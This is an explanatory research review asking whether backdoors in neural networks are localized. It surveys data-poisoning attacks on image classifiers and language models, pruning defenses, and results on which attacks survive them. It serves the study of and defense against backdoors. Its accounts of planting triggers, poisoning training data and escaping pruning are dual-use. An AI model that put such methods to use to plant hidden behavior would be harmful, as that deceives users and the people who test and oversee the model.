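# Is backdoor localization intrinsic, or an artifact of how standard attacks are built?

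## What does it mean for a backdoor to be localized?

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behavior that a neural network shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. On all other inputs the network behaves as expected, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. In many of the backdoors that researchers build in the lab, a handful of the network's internal parts react strongly to the trigger, and deleting those parts removes the hidden behavior. Whether backdoors are localized by nature depends a good deal on what "localized" means, because researchers use the word for several properties, and a backdoor can have one without the others.

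### Two examples and some terms

In the classic example of a backdoor, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) trained a classifier of US traffic signs that labeled a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a small sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. Accuracy on unmarked signs dropped by less than 1%. To show why this is possible, the paper describes two networks side by side. One classifies the sign, the other only checks for the sticker, and a final layer lets the second override the first. A real attacker usually cannot add a second network because the user has fixed the architecture, so the sticker check has to be built into the weights of the one network. Localization is about where in that network the check ends up.

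Language models can carry backdoors too. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included 250 poisoned documents. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary prose, followed by a trigger string and several hundred random tokens (word fragments). The trained models wrote gibberish when the trigger appeared in the prompt and coherent text otherwise. For the largest model, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

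Gu and colleagues define the trigger as any secret property of the input that the attacker chooses, so it can be a sticker or a phrase, but also a pair of sunglasses on a face or a slight warp of the whole image.

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the network does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the network's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) rebuilt a face recognizer that identifies anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. Its ASR was 100% and its clean accuracy was 97.8%. These measures have to be adapted for text. In a further experiment, Souly and colleagues used a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. They measured ASR as the share of triggered outputs that switched, and clean accuracy as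 the share of untriggered outputs that did not.

Clean accuracy is a poor way to detect backdoors, and a small theoretical result helps explain why. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) exactly solved the case of a single neuron with a quadratic response, trained on two clusters of data after an attacker has shifted and relabeled a fraction π of one class. The poison moves the margins of the two clean classes by opposite amounts, which cancel to first order, so clean accuracy changes only on the order of π². Their analysis also shows how training on the poisoned data can produce a trigger detector that nobody designed. But because the model has only one neuron, the analysis cannot show how many neurons a backdoor would use in a real network.

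From here on, a unit is one neuron or one channel of a convolutional layer. A channel is a set of neurons that apply the same filter at different places in the image, so it counts as one unit. Pruning a unit means removing it or setting its output to zero.

What the attacker can change also matters for localization. In data poisoning, the attacker alters only the training examples. Dirty-label poisoning changes the labels of the triggered examples to the target class, while clean-label poisoning leaves them correct. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes that clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned examples but assume a more realistic attacker. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "supply-chain attack" for an attack in which the attacker controls the training process or edits the weights directly, then hands over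 the finished model. If the attacker can only poison data, the training algorithm determines where in the model the trigger response goes, whereas an attacker who controls the weights can choose the location.

### Five things "localized" can mean

A statement that a backdoor is localized could be any of these:

1. Few weights were changed. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, planted a working backdoor by flipping a single bit of a model's stored weights, using a hardware attack that disturbs computer memory.
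2. Few units respond to the trigger. Here one compares each unit's output with and without the trigger and looks for the ones that jump.
3. Removing few units stops the backdoor. This is what a defender who prunes a network is counting on.
4. Few units suffice to reproduce the backdoor. The test is to run the network on a clean input, overwrite a few units with the values they take on a triggered input, and see whether the attacker's output appears. Researchers call this activation patching.
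5. One activation direction carries the backdoor. The outputs of all the units in a layer form a vector, and the trigger moves that vector. The claim is that it moves along one line, which may be a mix of many units, and that the behavior depends on the movement along that line.

The first is about how the backdoor got in, and the other four are about how it works once it is there. Most work on image classifiers studies how units respond and what happens when they are pruned, and it often treats one as evidence for the other.

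### Measuring the response

The usual measure of how strongly a unit reacts is the trigger-activated change, or TAC. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, introduced it for a small image classifier that they had backdoored themselves. For unit k it is

TACₖ = (1/|D|) · Σ ‖Fₖ(x) − Fₖ(x′)‖₂

where the sum runs over the clean inputs x in a test set D, x′ is the same input with the trigger added, and Fₖ is the unit's output. A channel outputs a whole grid of numbers, so the double bars take the length of the difference. The average makes sense because, as *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) puts it, the same trigger tends to activate similar neurons on different inputs. Computing TAC requires the trigger, which a defender normally does not have. It is a tool for studying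 known backdoors.

TAC can be misleading because a visible trigger, such as a sticker, also changes the activations of a clean network. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a measure that divides each channel's TAC by its TAC in a clean network trained on the same data. The results also depend on which layer is measured and how its channels are summarized. One attack in the paper's comparison runs through a single channel per layer. It stands out clearly when the paper reports the largest TAC in the final convolutional layer, but much less when the paper averages its combined measure of trigger response and influence over all the channels in that layer.

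*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses the name TAC for a signed version, the plain average of the activation change, which gives a vector v with one entry per unit. The two versions can give different values for the same unit. If a unit's activation rises by 10 on half the inputs and falls by 10 on the other half, its TAC is 10 under the formula of Zheng and colleagues, but its average change is zero.

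Given the shift v, one would like a single number for how many units share it. A convenient one is

N = (Σ vᵢ²)² / Σ vᵢ⁴

Physicists call this the participation ratio. If each unit's share of the shift is pᵢ = vᵢ² / Σ vⱼ², then N is 1 / Σ pᵢ². When k units shift equally and the rest don't shift, each share is 1/k, the squared shares add up to 1/k, and N is exactly k. When the shifts are uneven, N falls between 1 and the number of units that shift. For example, in a layer of 100 units where one shifts by 10 and the other 99 by 1, N is about 3.9. Multiplying the whole shift by a constant doesn't change N. N describes only the response, not what later layers do with it.

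### A layer of 100 units

Suppose two backdoored networks each compute the score of the attacker's target class as a weighted sum of the outputs of 100 units. In case A, the trigger adds 10 to the output of one unit, which has weight 1. In case B, the trigger adds 1 to the output of every unit, and each unit has weight 0.1. The target score rises by 10 in both cases, so the two backdoors are equally effective, judged by their effect on the target score.

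| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Shift caused by the trigger | 10 in one unit | 1 in each of 100 units |
| Rise in the target score | 10 | 10 |
| Effective count of units, N | 1 | 100 |
| Rise left after pruning the five most responsive units | 0 | 9.5 |
| Rise left after removing the direction v | 0 | 0 |

Pruning five units in case A removes the one that matters and four that don't. In case B, it removes five contributions of 0.1 each and leaves the other 95. To halve the effect in case B, a defender would have to prune half the layer, and would find no outliers to prune first because every unit has the same TAC.

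Removing a direction v, by contrast, means subtracting from every activation vector a its component along v, which is (a·v / ‖v‖²) v. The trigger's shift is v itself, so this removes the shift completely in both cases. It also removes any legitimate information along v. That loss could be large in case B, because the target score depends on the layer's activation along exactly this direction.

If the score in case A depends only on the shifted unit, case B is case A after a rotation. In both cases, the shift has length 10 (in case B, the square root of the sum of 100 ones), and the vector of read-out weights has length 1 and points the same way as the shift. The effective count differs because it depends on the choice of axes, but the shift lies along a single direction whichever axes we choose. In a real network, there is some reason to treat the individual units as the natural axes, because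 the network applies its nonlinear function to each unit separately. This is one reason to expect A and B to behave differently under training.

### Why one kind of localization does not imply another

A backdoor can change few weights and still depend on many units. Suppose the network in case B has no backdoor yet. The sticker raises the target score by 10, but the correct class leads by 12 without it, so the answer stays right. An attacker then adds 3 to the bias of the target class, which changes only one parameter. The correct class still leads by 9 without the sticker, but the target wins by 1 with it. All 100 units respond to the sticker. Pruning five of them lowers the target score by only 0.5, so the target still wins. Copying the triggered values of five units into a clean run raises the target score by 0.5, but the target needs more than 9 to win.

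Changing weights throughout a network also doesn't imply that the backdoor is spread out. Data poisoning can alter nearly every weight, because the poisoned examples affect the updates throughout training. The backdoor could still be localized as in case A, with one unit that responds to the trigger, stops the backdoor when pruned, and reproduces it when patched.

A strong response in a few units is weaker evidence of localization than it seems. Xu and colleagues take a high TAC to mean that a neuron is strongly related to the backdoor. A year later, Tajalli and colleagues, including Xu, note that a channel with high TAC need not influence the final prediction. Suppose one of the 100 units in case B jumps by 50 when the trigger appears, but no later layer uses its output. The effective count falls to about 1.1, which looks like extreme concentration. Yet the trigger still raises the target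 score by 9.9 after that unit is pruned, and patching the unit into a clean run doesn't change the score.

Stopping a backdoor by removing units shows that they are necessary, while reproducing it by activating them shows that they are sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the difference with logic gates. If an output needs both A and B, disabling either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If it needs only A or B, either one is enough, and disabling one does nothing. The same can happen when a trigger shifts 100 units. If a later unit fires only when all 100 have shifted, removing any one of them stops the backdoor, even though no small group could reproduce it. If the later unit fires when any of the 100 has shifted, a single unit can reproduce the backdoor, and pruning the other 99 leaves it intact.

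Such redundancy occurs in real language models. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup attention heads, which take over part of a task when a researcher disables the heads that normally do it. They cite a case where the backup made up about 70% of the lost effect. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, shows that patching and deletion can disagree even without any backup mechanism. In an idealized network where the parts' contributions add up, patching a part changes the output in proportion to the difference between its activity on two inputs, while deleting it changes the output in proportion to its activity on one of them. Neither effect bounds the other, and Khemais constructs pairs of inputs on which patching any one part flips the decision but deleting any one part does not. So a successful patch identifies one place from which the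 behavior can be controlled. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticizes researchers for often describing that place as "the" mechanism.

A single direction can fit all of these patterns of units. If only one unit responds, the direction is that unit's axis, and in case B it is an equal mix of all 100. However, five units that respond to different degrees on different inputs may need up to five directions. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) computes a candidate direction by subtracting the average activation on clean inputs from the average on triggered ones and scaling the result to length 1. Almost any trigger produces such a difference, so finding one is weak evidence that the backdoor is localized. The more important test is whether removing the direction stops the backdoor, which has to be determined by experiment in real networks because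 the shift varies from input to input.

A backdoor can also be localized at one stage of the computation and distributed at another. *LLM Forensics* (2026) distinguishes features that detect the trigger, features that carry the signal onward and features that change the output. In the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, many early-layer attention heads process a nine-token Latin phrase and combine the result at a single position in the text. Whether that backdoor counts as localized or distributed therefore depends on the layer.

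### What "intrinsic" and "artifact" would mean

Localization would be intrinsic if every possible network with high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate carried the trigger response in only a few parts, no matter who inserted the backdoor or how. As a matter of logic, this is false when the parts are units, because Gu and colleagues define a backdoor by its inputs and outputs, and case B meets that definition. The claim is worth investigating for networks that people can actually train or edit. If it held for those networks, an attacker who tried to spread the response over many units would lose attack success or clean accuracy.

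Localization would be an artifact if it came from the design of the attacks researchers study. Many of these attacks use a fixed, conspicuous trigger and a single target class, with no penalty for concentrating the response. Localization should then weaken or vanish if the trigger is subtler, the backdoor is inserted another way, or the attacker knows that the defender will prune.

Localization could also fall between intrinsic and artifact. Ordinary training may tend to put a new, simple rule into few units whatever the trigger looks like, even though an attacker who controls the training process could spread it out. If concentration results from ordinary training in this way, a defender could rely on it against someone who can only poison data, but not when using a model already trained by a stranger. The answer may also differ between units and directions, since a backdoor like case B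 escapes pruning but is still fully concentrated along a single direction.

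## How concentrated are backdoors made by ordinary data poisoning?

When an attacker poisons an image classifier's training data without trying to hide the backdoor, the response to the trigger is usually concentrated in a small share of the network's units. In one widely used network, removing 41 of about 4,800 units cuts a simple backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0.2%. Researchers took several years to reach results like this, and the earliest experiments are weaker evidence of concentration than they appear.

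### Units that fire only for the trigger

Gu and colleagues examined backdoored networks that classify handwritten digits and larger ones that classify traffic signs. In the digit networks, the trigger is a single bright pixel or a small pattern in the corner of the image, and some of the 16 filters in the first layer had visibly specialized in it. The traffic-sign networks, whose trigger is a sticker on the sign, had no such filters. Signs and their stickers appear at many sizes and angles, so Gu and colleagues suspect that the network builds up its sticker detector over several layers. In the last convolutional layer, which has 256 channels, they found three distinct groups of neurons that fired only when the sticker was present. The sticker left the rest of the layer unchanged.

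Gu and colleagues also reused the backdoored network for Swedish traffic signs, keeping its convolutional layers and retraining the rest on clean images. Multiplying the incoming weights of the three groups of units by 20 before retraining lowered accuracy on signs with the trigger from 61.6% to 45.1%, so these units do influence the output. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 68.3%, which would not happen if the units were inactive on every clean image. Either they were already weakly active on some clean signs, or the larger weights activated them.

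### The 2018 pruning experiments

Liu and colleagues based a defense on this dormancy. The defender runs the network on clean images, ranks the units of the last convolutional layer by average activation, and prunes them, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy drops by more than 4%.

They tested it on three networks: the face recognizer with the sunglasses trigger, a spoken-digit recognizer that reported the next digit up when a noise pattern was present, and a traffic-sign classifier that misread the sign in any way when a sticker was present. Attack success fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. (The starting figures vary by about a point between experiments in the paper.) The traffic-sign result is not comparable with the other two, because any misclassification counts as success and the figure is the share of the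 network's clean accuracy that the trigger destroys.

Attack success collapsed only after 68% to 82% of the layer's channels were removed, which is 174 to 210 channels in a layer of 256. These drops are therefore not strong evidence that few units carry the backdoor.

The number is so high because of the pruning order. Liu and colleagues describe three phases: the defender first removes units that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, then units that only the trigger activates, and finally units that the clean task needs. Most of the early pruning therefore has no effect. The experiment shows that the backdoor depends on units somewhere in the lower part of the dormancy ranking, but not how many. The sharp drop in success could occur if the backdoor used a handful of units that happen to come late in the order, or if it had many backups and kept working until the last was removed.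 Distinguishing these cases requires removing the suspicious units while leaving the idle ones in place.

Clean accuracy had barely changed when two thirds or more of the layer was missing, so the network's performance on clean inputs also depended on a minority of its units. A backdoor that uses few units in such a network may be no more concentrated than the network's other functions.

Liu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, a short round of further training on clean data, without pruning. They reason that this should not remove a backdoor whose units are silent on clean inputs, because gradient descent only changes the weights of units that fire on at least one training input. The traffic-sign backdoor roughly matched this prediction, with its success rate falling only from 99% to 92%. But the speech backdoor fell from 77% to 44%, and the face backdoor disappeared. The units behind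 the face backdoor probably fired on some clean faces, even if their average activation was low. Changes in later layers could also explain the result.

### Better ways to pick the units

Later methods replace dormancy with other signs that a unit belongs to the backdoor.

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, start from the idea that a backdoor unit is quiet on clean inputs but easy to wake. They scaled each unit's weights and bias up or down by a limited percentage, choosing the changes that did the most damage on clean images. Backdoored networks broke down sooner than clean ones, and most of their mistakes went to the attacker's target class, even though no image contained the trigger. Their method, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), gives every unit a mask value m between 0 and 1 and minimizes

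α · L(m) + (1 − α) · max L(m + δ)

Here L is the network's loss on a small set of clean images, and the maximum is over all permitted changes δ to the units, including changes to their biases. The first term keeps the network accurate, the second makes it stable under the worst of these changes, and α sets the balance between them. ANP then prunes the units whose mask value is below 0.2.

Channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP), from Zheng and colleagues, needs no data at all. If a small patch can flip the network's answer, they argue, then some channels must react strongly to small changes in the image. The Lipschitz constant of a channel is the largest possible ratio between the change in its output and the change in the input that caused it. The exact value is hard to compute, but the weights give an upper bound. For channel k in layer l, it is

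σ(wₖ) · σ(W₁) · σ(W₂) · … · σ(Wₗ₋₁)

where σ is the largest factor by which a set of weights can stretch a vector. All the channels in a layer share everything after the first factor, so it is enough to compare their σ(wₖ). CLP prunes a channel if this value is more than three standard deviations above the layer's mean. In the BadNets network that Zheng and colleagues examined, most of the channels with unusually high TAC also had unusually high bounds.

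Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, assume that the clean task and the backdoor use largely separate units, though they allow for some overlap. Their method, RNP, first trains the network to misclassify clean images until its accuracy is no better than chance. This ruins the clean units but mostly spares the backdoor, so the network tends to predict the target class for every input. RNP then learns a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each filter to recover as much clean accuracy as possible. It treats filters whose multipliers drop toward zero as likely backdoor filters and prunes them from the original network.

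Zheng, Tang and colleagues, who developed CLP, also proposed a statistical test in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*. It uses the largest value each unit computes before its nonlinear function is applied. In a normal unit, these values form roughly the same bell curve for clean and triggered images. They assume that a backdoor unit produces two curves with different centers or widths. A defender who has the poisoned training set can detect this mixture by its lower entropy, because a single bell curve has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same variance. A defender with only clean images can use the averages that many networks store in their batch normalization layers during training. Those averages include the poisoned images, so in a backdoor unit they differ from the averages on clean images.

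This paper also states the assumption behind pruning defenses that at least one backdoor unit exists. It defines a backdoor unit as one whose removal, on its own, improves the network's predictions on triggered inputs by more than some threshold. A backdoor with enough redundant units would violate that assumption.

### How many units does it take?

These methods prune units suspected of carrying the backdoor rather than idle ones, so the number of units they prune is more informative. Much of the work uses ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small color pictures in ten classes. Wu and Wang count 4,810 units in this network. The success rate of a BadNets backdoor was low once they had used ANP to prune about 5% of the units, or roughly 240.

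RNP pruned fewer units. Li and colleagues used it to stop a BadNets backdoor by pruning 41 units, less than 1% of the network, while clean accuracy fell from 93.4% to 92.2%. Of the 12 attacks they tested, Blend, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, required the least pruning, at 28 units. WaNet, which warps the image slightly, required 92. The most was 155, for an attack that makes the network's internal features for poisoned and clean images similar. Li and colleagues conclude that complex attacks create more backdoor units. Even 155 units is only about 3% of the network, although three of the 12 attacks still succeeded 11% to 15% of the time after pruning.

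These counts are upper bounds on how many units a defender has to remove, and some are very loose. Wu and Wang pruned 233 units to stop Blend with ANP. Li and colleagues ran ANP against Blend on the same architecture and dataset and pruned only 42, leaving almost the same attack success rate (0.50% against 0.46%). A better-tuned defense seems a more likely explanation than a backdoor five times smaller. Pruning more units doesn't always help. When Wu and Wang searched harder for sensitive units, ANP removed 296 but left Blend with a 31% success rate, because it picked the wrong ones.

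Whenever CLP stops a backdoor with its threshold set at three standard deviations above the mean, it does so by removing fewer than 10% of the channels in each layer. This follows from Cantelli's inequality, which implies that fewer than a tenth of the numbers in any list can be more than three standard deviations above their mean. On CIFAR-10, Zheng and colleagues report that CLP cut the average success rate of seven attacks from 98.7% to 2.8% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points.

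The smallest count of pruned units comes from a four-layer digit recognizer that Wu and Wang backdoored. Pruning two units in its second layer reduced attack success to 0.43% and left clean accuracy at 99%. Pruning 150 units in the later fully connected layer still left attack success at 4.4% and lowered clean accuracy to 92.5%. Because the same backdoor was compact in the second layer but much harder to remove from the later one, Liu and colleagues, who pruned only the last convolutional layer, may have chosen a poor layer to prune.

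These experiments are all about removal, and none shows that a few units are enough to produce the attacker's output. Wu and Wang came closest when they pushed clean images into the target class without the trigger, but they perturbed all the units at once.

### Twelve attacks on the same network

Xu and colleagues made the broadest comparison, as a baseline for their own attack, which they designed to survive pruning. They used 12 existing attacks to backdoor ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. For attacks that used poisoning, they poisoned 5% of the training images by default. They then plotted the TAC of 512 channels near the end of the network. TAC was much higher than in a clean network, and a few channels stood out from the rest.

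They also checked whether those channels matter by using the real trigger to prune every channel whose TAC exceeded a threshold. For each of the ten attacks they tested this way, some threshold stopped the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high. This is better evidence than the plots alone, but it doesn't show how many channels were involved, because they report the results only by threshold.

The table shows the attack success rate, in percent, that Xu and colleagues measured after four defenses that don't use the trigger. Fine-pruning is Liu and colleagues' dormancy pruning followed by fine-tuning.

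| Attack | Attacker controls | Fine-pruning | ANP | CLP | RNP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small patch) | data | 71.71 | 1.06 | 49.02 | 13.82 | 33.90 |
| LC (clean-label) | data | 93.57 | 24.43 | 0.38 | 33.60 | 37.99 |
| Blend (faint overlay) | data | 99.99 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 57.98 | 39.71 |
| AdvDoor (adversarial perturbation) | data | 98.69 | 28.83 | 6.13 | 44.60 | 44.56 |
| Adap-Blend (faint overlay, varied in training) | data | 95.50 | 67.73 | 99.62 | 1.56 | 66.10 |
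| Narcissus (clean-label, imitates the target class) | data | 96.54 | 49.18 | 97.82 | 94.59 | 84.53 |
| IAD (new trigger for each image) | training | 1.22 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| SSDT (works on chosen classes only) | training | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 3.30 | 1.47 |
| WaNet (slight warp) | training | 4.60 | 0.49 | 2.12 | 3.17 | 2.59 |
| DFBA (one edited neuron in each layer but the last) | weights | 0.03 | 9.55 | 9.57 | 0.90 | 5.01 |
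| Bpp (image quantization) | training | 18.89 | 2.97 | 1.89 | 5.79 | 7.39 |
| DFST (training that discourages simple features) | training | 93.84 | 3.72 | 3.53 | 12.68 | 28.44 |

After fine-pruning, all six attacks that only poison data still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Some other method stopped most of the same backdoors, so their units could be found but were not the most dormant ones. The 2018 experiments conflated dormancy with concentration, which is a separate property.

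The best result against each attack is a better guide to concentration than the average across methods. If any method can stop a backdoor by deleting a small set of units, the backdoor depended on that set, and the other methods failed to find it. BadNets has an average attack success rate of 33.90%, but ANP reduces it to about 1%. For ten of the 12 attacks, at least one of ANP, CLP and RNP reduces the success rate below 10% while lowering clean accuracy by less than five points.

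The exceptions are Adap-Blend and Narcissus, neither of which was trained to resist pruning. RNP cut Adap-Blend's success rate to 1.56%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.7% to 78.6%, which would make the network useless to most people. Against nominally the same attack, Li and colleagues pruned 78 units and cut the success rate to 1.09% while losing less than two points of accuracy. So Adap-Blend can be fairly concentrated, at least in some training runs.

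Adap-Blend survives some pruning methods much better than plain Blend. Both lay a faint pattern over the image, and Xu and colleagues used the same blending strength for both. ANP and CLP almost eliminate Blend, but leave Adap-Blend with success rates of 68% and nearly 100%. To make triggered and clean images look alike in the network's features, Adap-Blend gives some of the poisoned images their correct labels, varies the trigger during training and uses a stronger one at test time. A data poisoner can make these changes to images and labels without altering the training process. They seem to be enough to hide the backdoor from some pruning methods, whether or not they spread it over more units.

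Narcissus is the more serious exception, because the best of the four defenses still left it at 49%. Part of the reason may be that its trigger is made of features the network already associates with the target class. The clean task would then need the units that respond to the trigger, so removing them would harm performance on that task. Neither this kind of trigger nor correct labels can be enough alone, because CLP stops both AdvDoor, whose trigger also exploits features of the target class, and LC, which also leaves the labels correct. Perhaps Narcissus survives because it combines the two, but Xu and colleagues did not test its ingredients separately.

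Every attack that only poisons data has a higher average than every attack that controls the training or the weights, even if fine-pruning is left out. One might expect the attacker's level of control to have the opposite effect. Xu and colleagues suggest that a nearly invisible trigger changes the pixels so little that the network needs a more influential internal feature to act on it, and that such features are easier to find. This would explain some of these cases.

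### How far the results carry

The studies agree partly because their experiments overlap. Wu and Wang, Li and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and the CLP paper all test BadNets, Blend, the clean-label attack LC and the input-dependent attack IAD, and all four mainly use ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. Researchers test these attacks because they are published and have code available, so "ten out of 12" is not an estimate of the share of all backdoors that are concentrated.

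Results vary widely even within this narrow setting. With 5% of the data poisoned, Zheng and colleagues found that CLP reduced BadNets's attack success rate to 6.42%, while Xu and colleagues got 49.02%. The two experiments used different learning rates and training lengths. RNP left Blend at 0.33% in its inventors' tests but at 57.98% in the later comparison, which used the defense's default settings. The attack success that remains after pruning therefore depends on the training run and the tuning of the defense as well as on the backdoor.

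The amount of poisoned data could matter too. Li and colleagues warn that RNP has trouble when 1% or less of the training data is poisoned, because the backdoor's units are then easier to confuse with clean ones. Zheng and colleagues saw little effect on CLP when they lowered the poisoning rate to 1%. An attacker who wants to avoid notice would presumably poison as little data as possible, so it would be useful to know which finding holds at rates well below 1%.

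The most worrying result for generalization came when Xu and colleagues changed the dataset and the architecture together, using larger images from 200 ImageNet classes and a newer convolutional network, InceptionNeXt. On CIFAR-10, CLP had cut the attack success rate to 2.12% for WaNet and 0.74% for IAD. In the new setting, the rates after CLP were 99.78% and 84.49%. The number of classes is probably not the cause, since Zheng and colleagues had used CLP to bring WaNet down to 1.57% in a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, which also has 200 classes. The remaining candidates are the architecture, the image size and the details of training. CLP was the only pruning defense in this part of the comparison, so the backdoors may have spread over more channels in the newer network, or they may have been just as concentrated in channels whose weights no longer looked unusual.

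## Why would training put a trigger response into few units?

Ordinary poisoning usually concentrates an image classifier's trigger response in a small share of its units, although the definition of a backdoor doesn't require this. At least three explanations are possible, and they predict different results when the attack changes.

According to the necessity explanation, a backdoored network behaves differently when the trigger is present, so something in it must check for the trigger. Perhaps that check has to be a compact switch, in which case every working backdoor would be compact, whoever inserted it.

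According to the training explanation, many settings of the weights fit the poisoned data, and gradient descent tends to find ones that put the trigger response into few units rather than spreading it across many. If so, the degree of concentration should vary with the starting weights, the learning rate and the optimizer. Features unrelated to backdoors should also be concentrated, and an attacker who controls training should be able to avoid concentrating the trigger response.

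According to the easy-trigger explanation, the response is concentrated in few units because the standard attack adds the same pattern to every poisoned image and always pairs it with the same wrong label. Few natural features predict a label so reliably. If this is the cause, the response should be less concentrated when the trigger varies, when it resembles ordinary features, or when the poisoned images are labeled correctly, even if the training procedure stays the same.

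The training and easy-trigger explanations can both be true. The necessity explanation fails for units, at least in a network with spare units. If we replace a unit that detects the trigger with 100 copies, each with the same incoming weights and a hundredth of the outgoing weight, the network computes the same function, but the response is now spread evenly over 100 units, as in case B. This argument does not apply to activation directions, because the copies always have equal activations, so the response still lies along one direction.

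Most networks have room for a trigger response. Liu and colleagues infer from the success of backdoor attacks that the victim networks have spare learning capacity, and the many idle channels they found in pruning experiments support this. Spare capacity explains how a network can learn a backdoor without getting worse at its main task, but it doesn't explain why the trigger response would be in few units, because a layer with many idle channels could spread the response over all of them.

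### How quickly networks learn the trigger

The main evidence that triggers are easy to learn is how quickly training reduces the loss, or error, on poisoned images. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the loss on clean and poisoned images separately. For all nine attacks, the loss on poisoned images fell faster than the loss on clean ones. For six, it was almost zero after two passes through the data. Two of the slower attacks work on the network's internal features rather than on pixels.

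Li, Koren and colleagues argue that a poisoning attack needs a trigger that is easy to learn, since a hard one would fail or require much more poisoned data. If they are right, practical poisoning attacks in general use easy triggers, not just the attacks researchers study.

*BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defenses, confirms the pattern in most cases but reports BadNets runs in which the loss on poisoned images was no lower than on clean ones. Those runs are hard to reconcile with the idea that fast learning explains concentration, because BadNets is among the more compact backdoors.

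Making the trigger more conspicuous doesn't always strengthen the response either. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, analyzed linear classifiers, varying the strength α of the trigger in training while keeping the test trigger fixed. For squared loss, and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, the learned weight along the trigger direction is approximately

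Aα / (B + Cα²)

where A, B and C don't depend on α. The weight rises, peaks at α = √(B/C) and then declines, because a small weight is enough to fit examples with a very strong trigger. Attack success also peaked and declined in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. The best trigger direction was the one along which the clean data vary least, so it helps the attacker if the trigger stands out from normal variation.

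The loss curves show when a network learns the trigger but not which units learn it. All the units in a layer could learn an easy feature at once.

### Large weights

The weights give more direct evidence about location. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) found that units whose activations change a lot when the trigger is added tend to have large weights. Larger incoming weights can make a unit react more to any input, including the trigger, which may explain part of this correlation.

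They also fine-tuned a network with a Blend backdoor on clean images for 100 epochs. The weights hardly changed because the network already classified clean images well and the gradients were tiny. Attack success fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%. They then tried a version of fine-tuning that perturbs each weight in proportion to its size before computing the update, and attack success fell to 4.9%. Over ten attacks, average attack success was 2.5% with this method and 38.8% with plain fine-tuning.

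Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, instead identified backdoor filters by removing one filter at a time and measuring how much the loss rose on clean and on triggered images. Most backdoor filters had larger weights than clean filters that were equally important for clean accuracy. They explain this by weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights that aren't needed to fit the training data. A filter that serves the backdoor keeps weights that the clean task alone would not maintain. Some filters mattered for both tasks, so ordinary backdoors aren't confined to units the clean task leaves unused.

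If a few units produce most of the trigger response, one would expect them to have large weights. But Li, Jiang and Yi also report that two advanced attacks, DFST and LIRA, can leave backdoor filters with small weights. DFST was one of the six attacks whose loss nearly vanished within two epochs in the 2021 experiments, so a network can apparently learn a backdoor quickly without giving the backdoor units large weights.

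### Growth from small weights

A two-layer linear model illustrates how gradient descent could concentrate a trigger response in a few units. Let r be the length of a hidden unit's incoming weight vector, and suppose its outgoing weight has the same size. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the unit's incoming weights and the trigger pattern, so that a unit with c = 1 detects exactly the trigger.

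If all weights start small, the network's output is close to zero, and the errors on the training examples stay nearly constant for a while. The units then grow independently of one another, as *Compressive Sensing* (2026), a review that covers this phase of training, explains for two-layer networks. Suppose for now that each unit's direction stays fixed. The gradient on its outgoing weight is proportional to c times r, and so is the gradient on r, which gives

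dr/dt = c g r, and therefore r(t) = r(0) · exp(c g t)

where g measures how strongly the trigger predicts the target label in the training data. By the time a unit with c = 1 has grown 100-fold, a unit with c = 0.5 has grown only 10-fold. Each unit contributes c·r² to the trigger response, so the better-aligned unit's lead has increased from 2 to 1 to 200 to 1.

Suppose a layer has 100 units that start at the same size, one with c = 1 and 99 with c = 0.5. The table shows how much of the trigger response comes from the best-aligned unit.

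| Training | Share of the best-aligned unit |
|---|---|
| None yet | 2% |
| Small start, fixed directions, best unit grown 10-fold | 17% |
| The same, grown 100-fold | 67% |
| The same, grown 1,000-fold | 95% |
| Large start, small updates (share of the change) | 4% |
| Small start, units free to turn, best unit grown 100-fold | 2% |

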